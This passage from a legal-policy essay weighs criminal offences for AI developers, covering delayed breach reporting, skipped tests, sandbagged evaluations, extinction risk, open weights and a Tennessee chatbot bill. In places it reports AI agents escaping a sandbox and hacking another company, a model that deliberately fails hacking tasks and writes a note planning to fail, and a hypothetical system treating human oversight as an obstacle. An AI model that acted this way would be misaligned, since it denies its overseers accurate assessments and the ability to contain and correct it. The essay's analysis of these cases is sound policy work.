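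The breach went unreported for 83 days. OpenAI may not have known about it for up to 54 of those days, and it could not have concealed a breach it did not know about, though it may have been careless not to look. The other 29 days are harder to excuse, but to convict someone of concealing the breach during that time, a prosecutor would have to prove several facts, most of which are not public.

| What a prosecutor would have to prove | What was known by early December 2026 |
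|---|---|
| The person had a legal duty to tell the government | Australia was still considering a reporting rule for such incidents |
| She knew of the breach | The security team did by 12 August, but it is unclear which managers did |
| She understood that the agent had no right to the data | OpenAI's email shows that somebody did by 10 September |
| She held the news back on purpose, and was not just checking it | Kwon says that staff were checking, but what they wrote to one another is unknown |

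The best evidence against deliberate concealment is that OpenAI reported the breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have found it otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But OpenAI published its long report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, two weeks after its security team had recorded the Medicare breach. An investigator would want to know whether anybody then suggested telling Australia, and who decided to wait.

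The delay was probably wrong, even with no reporting law. OpenAI's agent had found a hole in a government system that other attackers could have used, and a short warning would have let the agency close it. OpenAI later told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, although by then it was monitoring its training runs in real time. But an avoidable four-week delay does not prove a cover-up. On the known facts, the right response would have been a civil penalty under a clear reporting law. Slabe suggests that regulators could penalise missed reporting deadlines without proof of fault. A criminal conviction should require evidence that somebody wanted to keep the government from finding out.

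### Choosing not to know

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through old records. A company that never looked would have had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties can reward companies for not looking if the duties apply only to companies that assess their risks and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. SB 53 has this weakness, according to LawAI. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but they decide how thorough those assessments are.

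The incentive to skip a test can be very strong. Suppose Corvane's executive thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the hospital test will reveal something she must report, and that a report will delay the launch by 30 days. If the model would bring in $5 billion a year, the delay would cost about $411 million, so the expected cost of running the test is about $247 million. If the fine for skipping it is $1 million, she will cancel the test even if she is certain to be caught.

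Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, criminal law treats some people who avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who writes "cancel the test, or we will have to report it" plausibly meets both conditions.

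The doctrine does not help much in most other cases. A company that can afford only nine tests and skips a tenth is setting priorities, not deliberately avoiding the truth, and an executive who is merely unsure whether a model is dangerous does not believe that the danger is highly probable. The doctrine also requires that the fact being avoided be true. If inspectors later run the test and find the model harmless, there was no danger for the executive to avoid learning about, although she took the same risk as if the model had been dangerous.

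A duty to test avoids these difficulties, because skipping the test breaches the duty whatever the result would have been. LawAI similarly proposes a duty to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Neither duty can cover every imaginable danger, so a regulator would have to list the tests that matter most. Most breaches should lead to fines large enough to remove the $247 million incentive. Prison should be possible only for people who cancel a required test or switch off monitoring to avoid a report.

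### Results that are hard to read

Six successes against none is a clear result, but suppose instead that three volunteers succeed with the model and one without it. If the same four people would have succeeded either way, chance would put at least three of them in the model's group about 29 per cent of the time. One of Corvane's scientists thinks the model is dangerous, and another thinks the result is noise. If the executive believes the second scientist and reports nothing, she may be wrong, but she has not concealed a danger she knew about.

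The law can avoid this problem by requiring developers to report results, not conclusions. Corvane would then have to report "three of ten, against one of ten" and could add that it thinks the difference is meaningless. An executive who knowingly withheld those numbers could not defend herself by arguing about their statistical significance. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that the duty to report an incident should not depend on already knowing how serious it was, since the report is meant to help the government find that out. They suggest that a developer dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice first and a full account later.

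A large developer might run thousands of tests a year, and if it reported every strange result, officials could not read them all and might miss the important ones. Regular summaries would cover most results, and only events on a short list would need immediate reports. LawAI would also require developers to report anything they consider important for public safety. An offence based on that duty would punish only people who recognised a danger and kept quiet. But it would also reward companies that discouraged their staff from forming opinions about safety, so it would work only alongside a duty to report the listed events.

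A model can also hide its abilities from its developer. Suppose a model can complete 70 per cent of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately fails most of them, and Corvane honestly reports a score of 10 per cent. The report is badly misleading, but nobody at Corvane has concealed anything. The company may have been negligent if it used a weak test. The European Union's voluntary code of practice calls for developers to report results for a model whose abilities they have "fully elicited", which means they have worked hard to get its best performance.

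Corvane's position changes when an engineer finds a note in which the model plans to fail. She may not be sure what the note means, and what a model writes does not always explain what it does. But if a manager knows about the note and still reports only the 10 per cent, the report is a half-truth like the one about the five safety tests, and the manager should be liable on the same terms.

### Secrets worth keeping

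Keeping a discovery from the public can protect people. If Corvane's model finds a way into a common hospital system, publishing the method would help criminal gangs use it. Corvane should tell the manufacturer, the hospitals and the regulator, but say nothing in public until the flaw is fixed. The Medicare messages show a similar concern among government staff, who worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

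A defence of legitimate secrecy should therefore depend on who was not told. Fear of helping attackers is a good reason not to tell the public, but it is rarely a reason not to tell the victim, who needs the information to stop the attack. It is also a poor reason not to tell a regulator that can keep the information confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and officials must consider the risks to security and trade secrets before passing a report on. If Corvane doubts that the regulator's computers are secure, it can ask to report in person.

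Even justified secrecy has drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, helped people understand the Hugging Face attack because the discussion was public. LawAI complains that California may not pass incident reports to other developers who could suffer the same failure. The defence should lapse once the flaw is fixed, unless publishing the details would still help attackers elsewhere.

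### Reports that incriminate the reporter

A truthful report about an escaped AI agent may show that the engineer who ran the test was reckless. If the law punishes her for that recklessness and also for not reporting the escape, she must either confess or commit a second crime.

American courts allow some laws that require people to disclose information that might help prosecute them. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state could require drivers in an accident to stop and give their names. But in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), it held that the government could not punish a gambler for refusing to register, because gambling was illegal in nearly every state and registering would in effect have been a confession. A duty to report AI incidents is closer to the duty in *Byers*, because most incidents are not crimes. If legislatures made careless testing a crime,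 the duty would be more like the one in *Marchetti*, so a country that creates such an offence should design its reporting duty at the same time.

The simplest solution is to put the duty to report on the company, which has no right against self-incrimination in the United States, and to bar prosecutors from using an employee's own report against her. Under the European code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and LawAI discusses going further by offering protection from sanctions, similar to the protection pilots have. Prosecutors could still charge the employee if they proved her recklessness from other evidence, such as computer logs. A manager who deletes her report before it reaches the regulator should get no protection.

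## Cases on which the tests give no clear verdict

When facts are missing or people disagree about values, a legislature can apply every test carefully and still not know whether to create an offence. A court can find out whether Corvane's executive deleted a test record, but it cannot find out by experiment whether a machine far more capable than people would kill them all. People also disagree about whether there is anything bad about being fond of a chatbot, and no experiment would settle that.

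### Building a system that might end humanity

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, proposes an international crime called postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Her argument has four steps:

1. Humanity is near extinction when a process is under way that would kill everyone if it continued. McKinnon calls this an extinction mechanism.
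2. People who live through such a process lose their security, because they can no longer count on food, health or safety from violence.
3. International criminal law should protect basic human rights from widespread violation, and people need security to enjoy any of their rights.
4. International criminal law should therefore punish people who intentionally or recklessly start or worsen such a process.

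The second step lets McKinnon avoid disputes about whether it would be bad if no more people were ever born. Postericide wrongs the people who live through the danger, and almost any theory of legal goods protects their lives and health. Postericide would be an offence of abstract endangerment, which she compares to drink-driving.

With AI, a court would have difficulty knowing whether this type of conduct is dangerous. McKinnon follows the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks we can ignore exact probabilities when a possible loss is massive and preventing it would not be too burdensome. Shue also requires that we understand how the loss would happen and that the conditions for it are building up. McKinnon lists AI among the dangers that people understand less well than global warming or nuclear winter, so building advanced AI may not have met her standard in 2017. She does not claim that it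 did, and her detailed examples are about the climate.

*Extinction of the human species* describes a possible path to extinction in which a highly capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle, then changes the Earth's environment on a vast scale because it is indifferent to whether people survive. The start of this path is no longer far-fetched, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and attacked another company. But nobody has seen a system defeat every attempt to stop it or gain the means to kill billions of people. Legislators have no record for extinction comparable to the crash data they can use to set an alcohol limit for drivers.

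Prosecuting an international crime also requires a court. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce thinks a treaty on AI could borrow from the International Criminal Court's rules on cooperation between states. But he thinks governments are unlikely to let such a court try AI developers, and he notes that the existing court tries people, not companies.

In *AGI crimes?* (2024), Kamil Mamak argues that national criminal law, alongside international rules, can reduce the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He starts from the claim that AGI may threaten humanity's existence. Many writers infer that states must agree on international rules first because the danger is global, but Mamak thinks national "AGI crimes" might motivate governments to regulate further and faster.

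A state can legislate before there is a treaty, but it should not imprison a developer to get other governments' attention. A ban with that purpose would create the kind of message-sending offence that worried Gardner, unless it also made a catastrophe less likely.

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill of this kind, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that it would create new offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. The bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or disable human authorities. A prosecutor would therefore not have to prove a risk of extinction, but developers would have the same trouble testing for this ability as under the Sanders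 and Casar bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support the bill but is considering narrower measures.

The Japanese criminal lawyer Osamu Magata (2021), in *Arrival of Singularity and Role of Criminal Law*, explains why most existing offences do not fit the development of AGI. Many apply only after the harm has happened. Attempt offences require a specific danger, and preparation offences require an intention that AI researchers do not have. He suggests making it a crime to develop AGI without an appropriate program to prevent hostile behaviour or an appropriate safety system, but admits that people disagree about what "appropriate" means. The offence would amount to a ban on the research if "appropriate" means a safeguard that works and nobody yet knows how to build one, but it would forbid very little if any sincere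 attempt counts.

Reckless endangerment fits better than the offences Magata discusses. Under the Model Penal Code, people commit a misdemeanour if they recklessly do something that "places or may place" someone else in danger of death or serious injury. The offence does not require harm or an intention to cause it, but the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable. Jurors can use ordinary experience to judge the risk of firing a gun towards a house, but in a case about extinction they would have to choose between experts.

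Experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ widely. Oscar Pearce cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance that AI ends humanity within a century. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, cite surveys of thousands of researchers that put the chance of humanity losing control of future AI at 19 per cent. An average like this can hide wide disagreement. A hundred researchers would produce it if they all said 19 per cent, or if 80 said 1 per cent and 20 said 91 per cent. These estimates are also for AI as a whole, whereas a prosecutor would have to show how much danger one defendant had added.

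Recklessness also depends on what the defendant believes. Suppose two executives build identical systems. One has said publicly that hers has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, while the other sincerely thinks the idea is absurd. Only the first can be reckless, although the second may be more dangerous because she takes fewer precautions. Prosecuting the first would discourage executives from expressing their fears, and perhaps from examining them.

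The first executive will probably say that her risk was justified because a worse company would have built the system anyway. Suppose that if Corvane stays out, a careless rival will build it with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If Corvane competes, each company is equally likely to finish first. Corvane's system would carry a 5 per cent risk, but the rival would hurry, raising the risk from its system to 30 per cent. The overall risk is then 17.5 per cent (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30), so competing makes everyone slightly safer. If hurrying raised the rival's risk to 40 per cent, the overall risk would be 22.5 per cent, and competing would make everyone less safe. Nobody knows how much more careless the rival would become, so a court could not tell whether competing had reduced the risk.

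Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology nobody can control, so governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. A ban would remove the excuse that others will build the technology anyway, but a government may not join if it thinks it can control the technology even though others could not. *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*, published by the American free-market think tank CEI, describes malicious actors as the more pressing threat. A ban that stopped only law-abiding companies would not stop them.

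### Publishing a model that nobody can recall

Corvane now considers publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. Hospitals could run the model on their own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers could study it, and small companies could adapt it. Gangs could also use it and remove its safeguards by training it further. If Corvane sold access only through its own servers, it could cut off a gang it caught, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

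As with other remote harms, the danger depends on what strangers choose to do. It also depends on which models they can already get. Suppose 100 gangs attack hospitals and 11 would succeed with Corvane's model. If ten of those 11 would have succeeded with models that are already public, Corvane has added one successful attack. If only two would have, Corvane has added nine. An offence of making attacks substantially easier might therefore cover Corvane if it published in March, but not if it published in June, after a rival had released a similar model in May.

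Comparing each model with the best one already available can also hide the combined effect of many releases. If ten developers publish models one after another, and each model adds one successful attack, no single release looks serious, but together they double the number of attacks from 10 to 20. Comparing every model with what was available before the first release would count all ten added attacks against the last developer, including the nine that the others added. A licensing agency like the one Feinberg wanted for pollution could limit the total instead.

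The model may also help hospitals find and fix weaknesses before gangs exploit them. If it helps hospitals more than gangs, publishing it prevents harm, but whether it does may not be clear until long afterwards.

Nobody can undo the release, which is a reason to wait. Suppose releasing the model would bring hospitals and other users $100 million in benefits a month, and six months of further tests would reveal whether it could enable attacks costing $50 billion. The delay would cost $600 million. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the model has this ability, the tests prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 per cent, they prevent an expected loss of $500 million, which is less than the delay would cost.

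Publishing weights is not wrong in itself. Sharing research is usually admirable, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) an American appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech covers computer source code. But a narrow offence could still pass the tests. If Corvane knows that six of ten amateurs broke into a hospital's network with its model, compared with one of ten using the best public model, and that its safeguards are easy to remove, it is reckless to publish the weights the next day. Those six successes would be a poor basis for a conviction if five of ten amateurs had succeeded with the public model.

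### Training a chatbot to comfort people

In December 2025 a Tennessee senator, Becky Massey, introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to give a chatbot a friendly manner. Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), nobody could knowingly train an AI system to:

1. encourage or support suicide;
2. encourage or support criminal homicide;
3. provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations;
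4. develop an emotional relationship with someone or act as a companion;
5. act as a licensed health professional, or give information as if it were one;
6. act like a sentient human, or imitate human interaction, in a way that makes a user feel they could become friends;
7. encourage people to isolate themselves from family, friends or carers, or to hand over financial account details or other sensitive information;
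8. simulate a human being, for instance in appearance, voice or mannerisms.

All eight would have been Class A felonies, which in Tennessee include second-degree murder and carry a sentence of 15 to 60 years. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that the user was a child or that anyone was harmed. An aggrieved person could also have sued for $150,000 without proving how much they had lost.

National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that imitating human conversation is the whole purpose of a modern chatbot, and that "companion" and "emotional support" are vague terms. It added that developers seldom control how other companies adapt their models, and that a company might have to change its product nationwide to satisfy one state. The bill's definition of a chatbot excluded customer service bots, video game characters and smart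 speakers, but the offence covered training any "artificial intelligence", so these exclusions may have protected nobody. A nursing school that trained a simulated patient for its students would apparently have committed the eighth offence.

The legislature replaced the offence with a study. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *SB 1493* (2026) records that both chambers passed the new version on 23 April 2026 and that the study's report is due by 31 January 2027. *Research Plan* (2026), from TACIR, the state commission conducting the study, says that only one chatbot bill passed that session without becoming a study. That bill prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself to the public as able to serve as a qualified mental health professional.

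TACIR describes reports of people who allegedly became deluded, withdrew from others or harmed themselves after talking to chatbots. It also cites RAND research that found about one in eight teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice. Suicide and psychosis are serious harms, but this figure doesn't measure how many teenagers chatbots hurt. Some who seek support may have nobody else to talk to and may benefit from the conversations.

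It is also unclear who wrongs whom. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening. Corvane has wronged nobody if it trained the chatbot to answer kindly. But if it trained the chatbot to plead with him whenever he tries to log off, because lonely people pay for longer subscriptions, Corvane is exploiting him. The seventh aim covers some of this exploitation, but the third and fourth would also criminalize the kind answers. Some people think a friendship with a machine is degrading even if it makes the widower happy. Roxin holds that a legislature may not punish the developer for that reason, though a legal moralist might count it in favor of punishment.

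The bill's requirement that a developer act "knowingly" would not have solved the problem. A developer that sells a comforting chatbot knows it trained the chatbot to give comfort, but a developer whose chatbot encourages suicide has usually not trained it to do so, and TACIR notes that even developers cannot always predict what a chatbot will say. The bill could therefore have imprisoned the developer of a comforting chatbot but not the developer of one that had encouraged a teenager's suicide.

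### Why the tests stop short

| Test | Building a system that might end humanity | Publishing capable weights | Training a chatbot for emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-trivial harm | Passes on size, but the likelihood is disputed | Depends on what is already public | Unknown |
| Wrongfulness | Depends on the danger and on what rivals would do | Passes only if the developer ignores a serious added danger | Fails for ordinary comfort, passes for exploitation |
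| Protected value | Passes | Passes | Passes for health, fails for mere disapproval |
| Fault | Passes if the offence requires recklessness, but spares sincere optimists | Passes if the offence requires recklessness | Fails, because the developer need not know of any harm |
| Last resort | Unknown | Unknown, though a fine after release comes too late | Fails, because the state had not tried milder rules |

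The first case is difficult mostly because facts are missing. In the second, even a perfect test of Corvane's model would not settle the matter, because the harm depends on what others have published and what hospitals do. Research may show whether chatbots make people ill, but people would still disagree about whether a contented life with an artificial friend is a good one.

### When the facts are missing

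Husak's burden-of-proof constraint would rule out an offence until those proposing it had shown that the conduct was dangerous. This is a sensible rule when a mistake sends people to prison. But a risk of extinction might not be proved conclusively until extinction happens, and companies hold much of the evidence that could show the danger sooner. The state can require them to test their models and share the results, but the tests may not establish how a far more capable system would behave.

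A precautionary rule would let the state act against grave and irreversible harm before the evidence is conclusive. Magata explains that a new offence must normally be proportionate, which requires considerable certainty that the conduct is harmful, and asks whether a danger as great as human extinction could justify an exception. The best reason to make one is that a country can usually recover from a needless delay but not from extinction. However, people also die if the delay holds up a medicine that would have saved them. Precaution is also a weaker reason for blaming people than for stopping them. A plausible danger may justify ordering Corvane to pause a training run, but a prison sentence would condemn its executive for taking a risk that may never have existed.

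The penalty should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. On present evidence, a legislature could require AGI developers to submit to inspections and to stop when ordered, but it should not imprison someone merely for doing research that a minority of experts consider suicidal. McKinnon warns that a new crime might also lead the people responsible to hide what they are doing. Magata would respond by making it a crime not to report certain AGI research.

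An expiry date would make a precautionary law easier to correct. If an offence lapsed after three years, its sponsors would have to defend it again with new evidence, and a law based on a mistaken forecast would not last for decades. But a developer could stockpile chips and wait for the ban to end. Legislatures may also renew such laws with little thought, or make them permanent. In 2006 the US Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 expiring surveillance powers permanent. An expiry date is more useful if an independent body must publish a report on what the law has achieved before legislators vote on renewing it.

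### When people disagree about values

Further research will not tell a legislature how much weight to give a disputed value, but the legislature can choose to punish only people whose state of mind nearly everyone would condemn. An offence of intentionally training a chatbot to make users dependent, in order to extract money from them, would cover the company that exploits the widower. It would not cover the kind chatbot, so people could support the offence whatever they thought of artificial friends. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly bases liability for AGI on fault. It proposes personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties only for the most egregious cases.

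Narrow fault requirements protect honest people, but also people who avoid thinking about what their products do. Prosecutors can rarely prove an intent to create dependence unless someone wrote it down. Gross negligence is easier to prove, but only where the industry has accepted standards for a company to depart from, and AGI development has few.

Some legislators will object that criminal law always enforces disputed values, and that an elected parliament should choose them. Laws against cruelty to animals, for example, bind people who think animals do not matter. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks disagreement rules out legislation, but it does not justify 15 years in prison when a milder rule would express the same value. Tennessee could have required chatbots to remind users that they are machines, or limited what developers may offer to children, and let adults decide for themselves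 whether to use chatbots for company.

### When the answer depends on other people

A statute with a fixed definition of forbidden weights may soon be out of date. A regulator can instead compare Corvane's model with those already available, and order Corvane not to publish if the added danger is serious. As under the FRONTIER Act, only people who knowingly defied the order would commit a crime. A jury would therefore not have to estimate how many attacks the model might cause.

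An order to stop is useless once the weights are public, so developers of the most capable models would also have to give notice, say 30 days before publishing. That would slow harmless releases and give officials power over research they might dislike for political reasons. The regulator should therefore have to publish its reasons, with any dangerous details removed, and developers would need the same quick appeal to a judge as under a licensing scheme.

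The order should lapse if someone else publishes an equally capable model, because keeping Corvane's weights secret would then protect hardly anyone. An executive who defied the order before then should still be liable, because she did not know that anyone else would publish, and she was the one helping the gangs while her model was the only one of its kind.
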